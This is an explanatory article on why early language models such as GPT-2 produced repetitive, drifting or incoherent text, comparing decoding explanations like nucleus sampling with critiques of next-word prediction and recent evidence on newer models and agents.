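# Degeneration and incoherence in early language models, and why they largely disappeared

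## How GPT-2 wrote text, and the four ways it went wrong

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. It writes by picking a next word, adding it to the text and estimating again. Around 2019, text written this way had a well-known defect. It would read like competent human writing for a paragraph or two, and then one phrase would repeat over and over, an article about whales would turn into one about birds, or a dwarf who had charged at the enemy would turn out to have missed the battle. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, called this defect *degeneration*, meaning output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop even though the model predicts human text well. The models of 2026 seldom degenerate in ordinary use.

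Much of the early evidence comes from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It sometimes wrote well enough that its bad passages needed an explanation.

### One token at a time

GPT-2 works on *tokens*, each of which may be a whole word or part of one. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), the technical paper that accompanied the model, describes a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words have their own token, while rare words are split into several. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) reports roughly 1.1 tokens per word on ordinary web pages, so the examples below use words instead of tokens.

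For any stretch of text, the model outputs one number for every token in its vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. Multiplying these numbers along a text gives the probability of the whole:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and the bar means "given everything before it". OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token, by running it over human-written pages and adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

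To generate text with such a model, a user supplies an opening, called the *prompt*. The program computes a probability for each possible next token, chooses one, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. This is called *autoregressive generation*. The program cannot remove a token after adding it, and the model processes the tokens it generated exactly as it processes the prompt, so a badly chosen word affects the probabilities of the tokens after it. The model also has no outline to follow. McCoy and colleagues point out that people usually know what they want to say before they find the words, whereas most text generation by neural networks involves no explicit plan.

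A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take into account at once. GPT-2's held 1,024 tokens, twice as many as its predecessor's and somewhere above 900 words of English. Anything further back had no influence on the output. This limit does not explain most of the failures below, because they happen within a few hundred words of the prompt, when the beginning of the text was still in the window. One happens inside a single sentence.

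### From probabilities to words

The probabilities do not settle which word to write. A separate rule has to do that, and the name for it is *decoding*. Suppose a text begins "The old", and suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model with a very small vocabulary gives these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 | Likeliest word after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
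| man | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.38 | said (0.40) |
| house | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | stood (0.80) |
| river | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 | ran (0.60) |
| invoice | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | arrived (0.50) |

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable word. Here it picks "man" and then "said", so it writes "The old man said" every time. The pair has probability 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20.

Greedy decoding misses a more probable pair in the table because that pair starts with a less probable word. *Beam search* keeps several unfinished texts at once and compares their total probabilities. With two candidates, it keeps both "man" and "house", extends each, and finds "house stood", which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. Checking every possible text would be better still, but GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10<sup>47</sup> continuations of just ten tokens, so beam search is a practical compromise. It had worked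 well in machine translation, where the source sentence largely determines what to write.

*Pure sampling* picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of searching for the most probable text. It writes "man" half the time, "house" three times in ten, and "invoice" once in twenty. A single "invoice" does no harm. But if every position in a 200-word text carried the same 5% risk of a misfit, the text would contain about ten of them, and each would stay in the context and skew later predictions toward the wrong kind of text.

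*Temperature* controls how strongly sampling favors likely words. The program raises each probability to the power $1/t$, where $t$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At $t=0.5$, the probability of "invoice" drops from one in twenty to less than one in a hundred, while that of "man" rises to 0.68. At $t=2$, the probabilities move closer together, and "invoice" comes up about one time in eight. As $t$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020), a guide for programmers, warns that it then has the same problems as greedy decoding.

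OpenAI generated its published samples with *top-k sampling*. At each step, it discarded all but the 40 most probable tokens and picked one of those at random, weighted by probability.

### The release of GPT-2

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all later language models. It has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. OpenAI also trained three smaller versions, the smallest with 117 million parameters. The training text, WebText, came from slightly more than eight million web pages, which OpenAI found by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had rated well. At first the company released only the smallest version, citing the danger of misuse.

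OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, included samples of the model's writing, one of which became famous. A person wrote a two-sentence prompt about a scientist who finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued it as a news story. It named the species Ovid's Unicorn and invented a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who explored a valley and commented on the animals' dialect. The story had the flat tone of science reporting, but it mistakenly gave the unicorns four horns.

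These samples showed the public GPT-2 near its best, because OpenAI had chosen them by hand, though it thought them fairly representative. It printed the number of tries beside each one: ten for the unicorns, 25 for an acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy, 25 for a tirade against recycling, and one for a battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*. OpenAI estimated that the model produced something reasonable about half the time on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and said that it did poorly on technical or obscure ones.

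OpenAI also reported that the text could become repetitive, switch topics unnaturally, or contain "world modeling failures", such as fires that burn under water.

### Four failures

GPT-2's grammar was usually good. McCoy and colleagues examined words that GPT-2 had coined itself, such as "Brazilianisms", which it could not have copied from its training data. They judged 96% of the coinages well formed, compared with 99% in human text, and found that 94% appeared in grammatically correct contexts, compared with 97% in human text. GPT-2 was much less reliable on meaning. Its text failed mostly in how sentences related to one another, and it did so in four ways.

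A *repetition loop* is output that keeps repeating the same phrase or sentence. Hugging Face gave GPT-2 the opening "I enjoy walking with my cute dog" and decoded greedily. The model wrote that it was not sure it would ever be able to walk with the dog, repeated the sentence, and had started it a third time when it reached the 40-token limit. Holtzman and colleagues got a more striking loop from OpenAI's own unicorn prompt, using a half-size version of GPT-2 and a beam search with 32 candidates. The continuation, which never mentions the unicorns, begins like a news report about a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México. It then repeats the university's name, separated by slashes, until the excerpt ends.

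A better model did not necessarily repeat itself less. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu and colleagues, 2019) compared the smallest GPT-2 with an earlier network built specifically for stories. GPT-2 made more use of the prompt and was more sensitive to the order of events, but it was just as likely to repeat itself when the decoding rule favored the most probable text.

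*Topic drift* is movement away from the subject of the prompt without any reason in the text. Holtzman and colleagues ran the unicorn prompt a second time with pure sampling, and the text drifted so fast that it was incoherent. In the first sentence the unicorns become "cattle called Bolivian Cavalleros" that live in a desert. They say "Lunch, marge." A professor named Chuperas Omwell then tells Sky News about being interviewed by television reporters. Almost nothing remains of the prompt except that some animals talk.

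Drift could also be gradual. Another continuation from the same paper, produced with a milder form of sampling, starts with whales stranded on the coast of Western Australia, moves to pilot whales and their calves, and then to shrinking petrels and a lack of room for "new fowl". Radford and colleagues saw similar drift with the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in WebText. Given the first sentence and a half, GPT-2 reproduced the speech correctly under greedy decoding. Under pure sampling, it typically departed from the speech within 100 to 200 tokens but continued in Lincoln's style. For *The Next Word*, the journalist Seabrook (2019) tried a copy of the full model that OpenAI had trained further on *The New Yorker*'s archive. After three or four rounds of continuation, the text had moved far from his prompt.

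A *self-contradiction* is a statement that conflicts with something the same model wrote earlier in the same text. In the *Lord of the Rings* sample, Gimli the dwarf "had been in the thick of the battle but hadn't taken part in it". McCoy and colleagues collected other examples, including a 4 ml tank that holds 10.4 ml and a "no-knockout" version of a game whose purpose is that players can be knocked out. In a sample that Radford and colleagues printed without any selection, a Captain James Dall has a brother who is also called James, and late in his career he is promoted to second lieutenant, a rank below captain. He is also born in 1829 "during the Revolution", but this conflicts with history rather than with an earlier sentence, so it is the same kind of error as OpenAI's example of underwater fires.

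*Loss of thread* is failure to carry a story, an argument or a plan through to its end. Each sentence reads well, so the failure is harder to locate in any one line. OpenAI's recycling sample, chosen as the best of 25, begins by arguing that recycling ruins the environment, the economy and public health. Midway it turns to how factories make paper, and it closes with advice on how to "keep the recycling process running efficiently". It also gets briefly stuck, using "packaging materials" four times in one sentence, so a single text can show more than one failure. The *Lord of the Rings* story loses its thread too. The heroes win and make speeches, then Frodo and Sam suddenly wake up in Rivendell beside a letter about two Rings, although only one matters in Tolkien's plot. In Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander admired the story's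 outline, found the details "a mess", and compared the whole to a dream. After his own trials, Seabrook similarly concluded that GPT-2 could not write a long narrative with a structure that moves the story forward.

These are all single cases, several of them chosen because they were striking or funny, so they show what the failures looked like but not how often they occurred. In these examples, the kind of failure varied with the decoding method. The clean loops came from decoding rules that search for the most probable text, and the wildest nonsense came from pure sampling. The contradictions and lost threads appeared in OpenAI's best samples, which used the compromise between the two.

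### Two questions and three explanations

Why did these failures largely disappear from ordinary use within a few years? And do they come back when a model runs as an *agent*, a system that chooses actions, uses tools and reads the results in a loop for hundreds or thousands of steps?

People proposed three explanations almost from the start. The first was that the model's probabilities were good enough, but the decoding rule used to choose among them spoiled the text, so Holtzman and colleagues proposed a new rule, nucleus sampling. The second was that next-word prediction itself was at fault, because a model trained only on human prose is never trained to continue its own. *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models*, an overview written after GPT-2, adds that an ideal model of English would already rate a looping text as improbable. The third was that the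 models were simply too weak, in which case larger ones such as GPT-3 would improve without any change of method. Slate Star Codex guessed that "maybe this is just what bad prediction machines sound like".

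## The view that the sampling method was at fault

GPT-2 often assigned sensible probabilities to text even when its own writing was bad. See and colleagues took the first 15 sentences of human-written stories and made 14 copies of each, with one pair of neighboring sentences swapped in each copy. They then measured the probability of each version under the smallest GPT-2, which they had trained further on stories from a Reddit forum. The model gave the original story the highest probability about 98% of the time, compared with 7% expected from guessing. Yet when the same model wrote stories under a rule close to greedy decoding, one included the lines "I've always been a strong man. I've always been a strong man." The model had evidently learned what a sensible story looks like, but the decoding rule failed to produce one.

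Holtzman and colleagues made the fullest case that the decoding rule was at fault. They had to explain why maximizing probability produced loops while pure sampling produced the opposite failure, nonsense.

### Why the most probable text loops

The experiment used GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters. The researchers gave it the openings of web pages that OpenAI had kept out of the training data, each between 1 and 40 tokens long, and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. A passage counted as a loop if it ended with the same phrase of at least two tokens three or more times in a row. This strict definition excludes passages that repeat a phrase for a while and then stop, as well as passages that make the same point over and over in different words.

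They also measured *perplexity*, which expresses how improbable a text is, per token, according to the model:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had 12 equally likely options. One divided by the perplexity gives the typical probability of a token. Researchers usually want a model to have low perplexity on human text, because that means it predicts the text well. Holtzman and colleagues argued that text the model itself writes should have the same perplexity as human text.

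| Source of the text | Perplexity | Typical probability of a token | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 8% | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 67% | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 68% | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 29% | 8.86% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 6.88 | 15% | 0.78% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 640 | 13.82 | 7% | 0.28% |
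| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 8% | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 4% | 0.22% |

Greedy decoding ended in a loop in 73.66% of the 5,000 passages, and beam search did so in 28.94%. Wider beams looped less often, but largely because they produced shorter passages, which left less room for a loop. On the unicorn prompt, a beam search with 64 or more candidates produced no text, because stopping immediately was the most probable continuation it found.

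Beam search only approximates maximization, but a more thorough search would be unlikely to turn up good text. Human text is far less probable than what beam search already finds, so a search for even more probable text would move further away from it. At the average perplexities in the table, a 200-token passage from greedy decoding is about 10<sup>183</sup> times as probable as a human passage of the same length.

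A biased coin shows why even a perfect model would have this problem. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. Real sequences almost always contain a mix of about 60 heads and 40 tails in an irregular order. Someone who knew the exact probabilities but always wrote down the most likely outcome would still produce only heads. Improving the probabilities therefore can't fix this fault, which is the strongest part of the case against the decoding rule.

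Holtzman and colleagues suggested another reason, specific to language. They cited the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that people in conversation avoid stating the obvious. Human text therefore repeatedly uses less predictable, more informative words, and rarely stays in a high-probability stretch for long. From this they predicted that larger models and better architectures were unlikely to solve the problem as long as training used the same word-by-word objective.

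The forecast concerns maximization, so testing it means checking whether larger models still loop under greedy decoding. Good text sampled from a larger model is not evidence for or against it.

### Why pure sampling fails

Pure sampling draws each word with the probability the model assigns it, so less likely words still appear. In the experiment, 0.22% of its passages looped, slightly less than in human text. But its perplexity was 22.73, almost double the human figure, and many of its passages were gibberish.

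Holtzman and colleagues blamed the *unreliable tail*. At most points in a text, nearly all of GPT-2's 50,000 or so tokens would be wrong. The model gives each wrong token a very small probability, but together these probabilities add up to more than they should. If the tail's total probability is 5%, the same as that of "invoice" in the earlier example, a 200-word text will contain about ten words that don't fit.

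Each misfit also stays in the context and distorts later predictions. In the unicorn example, the invented name "Bolivian Cavalleros" appears in the first sentence and again in the last, and the word "unicorn" never appears.

### Cutting off the tail

The obvious repair is to delete the tail before drawing. *Top-k sampling*, the rule behind OpenAI's published samples, keeps a fixed number of tokens. *Nucleus sampling*, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed and which programmers also know as *top-p*, keeps a fixed amount of probability instead. It takes tokens in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold $p$. Formally, it keeps the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ for which

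$$\sum_{x\in V^{(p)}}P(x\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\ \ge\ p$$

Under either rule, the program then sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total $p'$, so that they add up to one again:

$$P'(x\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})=\frac{P(x\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{p'}\quad\text{for each token } x \text{ that the rule keeps}$$

The two rules behave differently because some positions in a text allow many good continuations and others allow only one. Take two invented cases:

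| | Flat: "For her next holiday she chose ..." | Peaked: "Once upon a ..." |
|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities | 40 well-known places at 2% each, 150 other places at 0.1% each, and 5% spread over the rest of the vocabulary | "time" at 96%, 39 other words with 3% between them, and 1% spread over the rest |
| Top-k with k = 40 keeps | the 40 well-known places | "time" and 39 other words |
| Nucleus with p = 0.95 keeps | all 190 places | "time" |

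In the flat case, top-k sampling excludes 150 good destinations and raises the probability of each well-known one from 2% to 2.5%. Nucleus sampling keeps all 150 and raises it only to 2.1%. In the peaked case, top-k sampling lets in 39 words, most of which do not belong, and picks one of the 39 in about one draw in 33. A smaller $k$ would help with the fairy tale but make the holiday even blander, and a larger $k$ would do the reverse. With nucleus sampling, the number of candidates varies with the shape of the distribution. For GPT-2, it tended to range from one to about a thousand.

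Nucleus sampling with $p=0.95$ brought GPT-2's text close to human text in perplexity and repetition, with 18 loops in 5,000 passages. Holtzman and colleagues also asked people to rate how typical the passages looked, and collected 20 ratings for each of 200 passages per decoding rule. They combined these ratings with the model's probabilities into a score that approaches 1 when a classifier cannot tell machine text from human text. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, pure sampling 0.67, and top-k sampling with $k=40$ 0.19.

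But top-k sampling with $k=640$ scored 0.94, only slightly below nucleus sampling, and it looped slightly less and had nearly the same perplexity. The scores also depend on an adjustment. A rule that gives most tokens zero probability scores near zero however people rate its text, so for this test the researchers mixed a tenth of the untruncated distribution back in. The experiment strongly supports cutting the tail somewhere sensible, but gives much weaker support for choosing nucleus sampling over top-k sampling with a large $k$.

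### Penalizing words already used

Programmers could also attack loops directly, by lowering the probability of tokens that the text already contains. The best-known rule of this kind is the *frequency penalty*. It works on the model's *logits*, the raw scores that the program converts into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. If $u_j$ is the logit of token $j$ and $c_j$ is the number of times that token has appeared so far, the penalized logit is

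$$u_j'=u_j-\alpha\,c_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because of the exponential, every earlier use multiplies the token's weight by $e^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, four uses cut the weight to 14% of its original value. A token that would have had a probability of 90% drops to about 55%, if none of its competitors has appeared yet, and the text has a fair chance of leaving the loop. A related setting, the *presence penalty*, subtracts a fixed amount once a token has appeared at all.

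The trouble is that good text repeats words too. A page of English may use "the" 15 times, and at the same strength this divides its weight by about 1,800. Names suffer in the same way, as do variables in a computer program, which have to recur exactly. A penalty strong enough to stop every loop would ruin ordinary prose. (The later DRY penalty is more selective, since it acts only on tokens that would extend a repeated sequence.)

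### The same model at different settings

If decoding causes repetition, changing the decoding rule should affect it more than changing the model. See and colleagues tested this by generating stories with top-k sampling, varying $k$ from 1 (greedy decoding) to the whole vocabulary (pure sampling). At each value, they generated 1,000 stories of 150 words from the smallest GPT-2 and 1,000 from the Fusion Model, a specialized story network.

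One measure was the number of different words in a story divided by its total number of words. Human stories scored 60%. At $k=10$ the Fusion Model scored 42.4%, and GPT-2 was hardly better, although its training data was 45 times as large. As $k$ rose, both models became less repetitive, and GPT-2 reached the human level at about $k=2{,}000$. Sentence length and the mix of nouns and verbs also approached human values.

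They also tracked the probability of each successive token. In human stories it rises slowly, because more context makes prediction easier. In the generated stories it rose faster, and fastest at small $k$. Holtzman and colleagues had noticed the same effect in repetition, where each repeat of a phrase raised the probability of the next. A rule that always picks one of the most likely tokens is then unlikely to break the loop.

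See and colleagues concluded that these problems were "*not* the fault of the models themselves". That is a reasonable conclusion about repetition at small $k$, but their comparison cannot show that model size played no part. The version of GPT-2 they tested was trained on more data than the Fusion Model but was smaller, with 117 million parameters compared with 255 million. They tested no large model, and no human readers judged the stories.

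### What better sampling left broken

Nucleus sampling produced the whale article from the previous section, which drifted from stranded whales to "new fowl". Holtzman and colleagues used the article to show off the method, printing it next to worse results from other methods, but conceded that the model seemed to have confused whales with birds. This mistake could not show up in their metrics, because an article can switch from one animal to another and still have the right perplexity and no loops.

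See and colleagues found the same limit when they raised $k$. As $k$ approached the size of the vocabulary, GPT-2's stories came close to human ones on most of the statistics measured, but text written at high $k$ lacked common sense and was incoherent from one sentence to the next. In a story written at $k=1{,}000$, the narrator has "hired the services of a dog" to help drive a car through a lawn. See and colleagues thought that further work on repetition was a poor use of effort, and that progress would have to come from better reasoning, knowledge and planning.

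Sampling rules could not have made text consistent with what came much earlier, because a sampling rule only chooses from the model's list of possible next tokens. Cutting off the low-probability tail removes words that fit nowhere in the sentence. But a word like "birds" in an article about marine animals can fit its sentence, fall inside the nucleus of likely tokens, and be wrong only because of something three paragraphs earlier. If the model's probabilities do not reflect that earlier passage, no sampling threshold can make up for it.

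The tail of low-probability words is part of the model, so blaming the tail for gibberish means blaming the model's predictions. If GPT-2's probabilities had been correct, pure sampling would have produced text as coherent as its training data, without truncation. Truncation therefore compensated for bad predictions, and the gibberish is fair evidence for the view that the model was too weak. The sampling explanation is right about loops under greedy decoding, where even a perfect model would give odd results.

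### Whether current models still need truncation

If truncation compensated for a model's weakness, better models should not need it. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested this on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. The models answered grade-school math problems and harder multiple-choice questions by writing out their reasoning. La Rosa ran all of them without truncation at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, and also ran ten of them with several truncation rules.

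Twelve of the 13 models kept their accuracy at a temperature of 1.0 with no truncation, the setting that Holtzman and colleagues called pure sampling. Their answers were typically 200 to 400 tokens long, at least as long as the passages in which GPT-2 had degenerated. Six of the ten models also performed well at higher temperatures, and for these six no truncation rule improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 percentage points, though with only 50 questions per task, a real gain of up to 9 points is still possible.

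The tail of unlikely tokens still exists, however. When La Rosa raised the temperature to 1.3, which gives those tokens more weight, six of the 13 models lost between 17 and 38 points on the multiple-choice questions. They lost points because they ran on to the length limit or never reached an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. La Rosa had another AI model inspect runaway texts from Llama-3.1-8B, the model that lost the most, and every text it inspected was degenerate. Truncation reversed most of the loss in the fragile models La Rosa tested it on, with the best rule bringing accuracy back to within six points of its level at a temperature of 0.7.

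So these models have a wider margin of safety than GPT-2 had, and training after the next-word stage affects how wide it is. Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B start from the same base model and differ only in this later training, but Hermes-3 lost 19 points while Llama lost 38. However, La Rosa tested questions with a single correct answer, so the results provide little evidence about stories or essays, for which Holtzman and colleagues designed nucleus sampling.

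Researchers still propose new truncation rules. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, and its inventors reported better accuracy on math problems. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reanalyzed the comparison and found that they had tried more than twice as many settings for min-p as for nucleus sampling, and more than ten times as many as for plain sampling. With equal tuning, the advantage disappeared. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports that its rule improves both creative writing and reasoning, and still works at extreme temperatures where older rules fail. This is the best recent evidence for truncation in open-ended text. However, La Rosa notes that on math problems in that paper, the older rules scored within a point of one another at a temperature of 1.0, and differences appeared only at temperatures above 2.

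In everyday use, truncation survives mainly as a default on open models. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), people almost always combine temperature with top-k or top-p. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) tested two small open models with their developers' recommended settings, including a top-k of 20 for one and 50 for the other. Compared with greedy decoding, these settings changed the share of one type of run that hit its length limit by at most 2.3 percentage points in 10 of 12 comparisons, and raised it by almost 10 points in the other two. A run can hit the limit because it is looping or because its reasoning is long, so this is weak evidence about loops. Still, the result differs greatly from that for GPT-2, where switching away from greedy decoding cut the share of looping passages from 74% to under 1%.

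The largest companies have mostly taken the sampling controls away. According to AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference page for programmers, earlier Claude models from Anthropic ran by default with nucleus sampling at $p=0.999$ and no top-k limit. That setting removes at most a thousandth of the probability, compared with a twentieth at 0.95. For the newer Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove temperature and top-p whenever a model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Google made Gemini 3.6 Flash ignore all three settings in July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a log of updates to developer documentation. Requests to that model that set a frequency penalty now produce an error, according to Google Cloud's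 *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. These changes show that the companies no longer expect customers to need their own truncation rule, though the companies may still apply a fixed one on their servers.

Low temperatures, by contrast, can still cause loops. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may lead to looping, particularly on complex math and reasoning tasks. Holtzman and colleagues would have predicted this, because a lower temperature moves sampling toward greedy decoding. However, Google says it optimized the model's reasoning for the default setting, so the loops may instead come from running the model in conditions that its training did not cover.

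### What the sampling view implies for agents

An agent writes far more text in one run than GPT-2 did, so it has more chances to sample a harmful token from the tail of the distribution. If one token in 10,000 were harmful, a 200-token passage would have a 2% chance of containing one, and a run of 100,000 tokens would contain about ten. La Rosa's results point the same way. In the three models that the study tested up to a temperature of 2.0, the output collapsed at lower temperatures on the task with longer answers. On this view, long runs should need a lower probability of harmful tokens than short ones, and stricter truncation should keep them coherent for longer.

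The view also implies that an agent gets stuck because its decoding rule keeps choosing the most likely continuation, so more randomness should free it. This is easy to test on an open model by restarting the agent from the same point at several temperatures. If it repeats the same failed action at all of them, the decoding rule is not the cause.

Changing the sampling method probably couldn't do much to stop an agent from repeating its actions, even in principle, because truncation and frequency penalties act on tokens. An agent can run the same failing test 20 times and describe each attempt in different words, and a penalty on repeated tokens would hardly affect that. The penalty would also make it harder for the agent to type the name of the file it is supposed to fix, because that name has to be the same every time. Google reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash gets into fewer spiraling loops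 during tasks than the previous version. The model ignores sampling settings, so a programmer whose agent gets stuck can no longer try raising the temperature.

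## The view that next-word prediction itself is at fault

Critics argued that the fault was in next-word prediction itself, in which case changing the decoding rule could not help much. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that predicting words never gives a program a lasting model of the situation it describes. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook (later Meta), argued that small errors accumulate until a long text is almost sure to be wrong. Researchers who studied loops found that each repetition of a sentence makes another more likely.

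### Words without a situation

Marcus set out his case in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020). He prompted GPT-2 with an unfinished sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, ending in "the total number is". GPT-2 gave a total of five. For a similar prompt about putting one cookie on each of four plates, it gave a total of 24 cookies.

GPT-2 had correctly predicted that a number should come next. Marcus argued that to get the right number, it would have had to track the objects as the story moved them around, which a next-word predictor does not do. He granted that GPT-2 was fluent, was often fairly good at staying on topic, and usually kept the same characters. He thought predicting words was enough for that, but not for understanding a text, which requires working out who did what to whom, where and why. This would explain why even GPT-2's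 best samples could include a grammatical sentence in which Gimli both fights in a battle and misses it.

According to Marcus, LeCun dismissed the trophy example as a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network to handle. Marcus answered with tests that involved no counting. He told GPT-2 that a man came from Delphi, in Greece, and a woman from Venice, in Italy, and asked for the man's most likely language. In three tries it gave Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". On a small benchmark he presented in December 2019, GPT-2 got about 20.6% right.

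GPT-2's three different answers to the same question are partly due to random sampling. Marcus looked at the words GPT-2 produced, not their probabilities, so Greek may have been much more probable than the other two answers. But a model that understood the situation well would have given Greek nearly all the probability, and sampling would then almost never have produced anything else. The varied answers are therefore evidence that GPT-2 didn't understand the situation well, though weaker evidence than three wrong answers would be.

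Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, held the opposite view. In 2019 he told *The New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. The trophy example makes this view plausible, because a machine can't reliably predict the word after "the total number is" without counting the trophies in some form. Marcus replied that people understand plenty of sentences they could never have predicted, such as Shakespeare's comparison of a person to a summer's day. This shows that understanding doesn't require good prediction, but it doesn't refute Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction requires understanding.

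Marcus therefore had good evidence that GPT-2 kept poor track of situations, but much weaker evidence that next-word prediction was the reason. GPT-2 may have been the wrong kind of program, or the right kind but too weak. See and colleagues' test with swapped sentences favors the second possibility, because it showed that GPT-2's probabilities contained information about the order of events. The direct test would be to train a much larger model the same way and ask it about the trophies.

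### Errors that compound

By 2023 LeCun had an argument of his own against the design. In a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, pictured all possible sequences of tokens as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability $e$ of stepping outside the smaller tree. The program cannot take a token back, so on this picture it never returns. An answer of $n$ tokens then stays correct with probability

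$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

which shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun called such models "doomed" and the problem unfixable without a major redesign. He had a redesign in mind. A system would first work out its answer in an abstract form, adjusting it until a cost function rated it as good, and would only then put it into words.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* applies the same arithmetic to tasks made of many steps. There, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) write $p$ for the probability of getting one step right, so that $p=1-e$. One step succeeds with probability $p$, two in a row with $p\times p$, and $t$ in a row with $p^t$. The *horizon* $H$ is the length of task at which the success rate has fallen to a chosen level $s$. Setting $p^H=s$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives

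$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The results, rounded to whole steps, are:

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this table. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an online essay that criticizes the argument, quotes a supporter of it who found the numbers discouraging. The supporter wrote that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat but would only double the length of coherent text. Sinha and colleagues found the same numbers encouraging. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it makes the possible task ten times as long. The next factor of ten takes only another 0.09 points. A researcher who measured only single steps might therefore conclude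 that progress had almost stopped while the possible task length was still growing fast.

Both readings of the formula are correct. For small error rates, $\ln(1-e)$ is close to $-e$, so the horizon at 50% success is about $0.69/e$. It is finite for any error rate above zero, as LeCun said, but a low enough error rate can make it as long as desired. For a 200-token passage to have an even chance of containing no fatal errors, the model's rate of fatal errors can be about one in 290 tokens. For a run of 100,000 tokens, it can be about seven per million. The formula sets no lower limit on the error rate, so it does not rule out a rate of seven per million.

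*Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a listener's notes on a lecture that May, reports that LeCun expected nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive models in five years. That would be 2028, and such models are still in general use in 2026. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience there in April 2026 that large language models are not the future of AI.

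### What the formula assumes

The algebra is sound, so any dispute has to be about whether it describes real models. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired.

The assumption of a constant error rate fails on almost any text. After "Once upon a", the next word carries hardly any risk, while a digit in the middle of a long sum may carry a lot. If the risk is concentrated in a few decisions, the exponent should be the number of those decisions, not the number of tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains ten such decisions, each with a 99% chance of going right, and every other token is safe. The answer then succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 0.004% if the 99% applied to every token.

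The assumption that errors are independent is no safer. LeCun himself called it "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview, printed as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. If errors instead make later errors more likely, long texts would fail sooner than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues, who use the formula only as an illustration, found that accuracy per step falls over a long task, partly because the model's earlier mistakes are still in the context.

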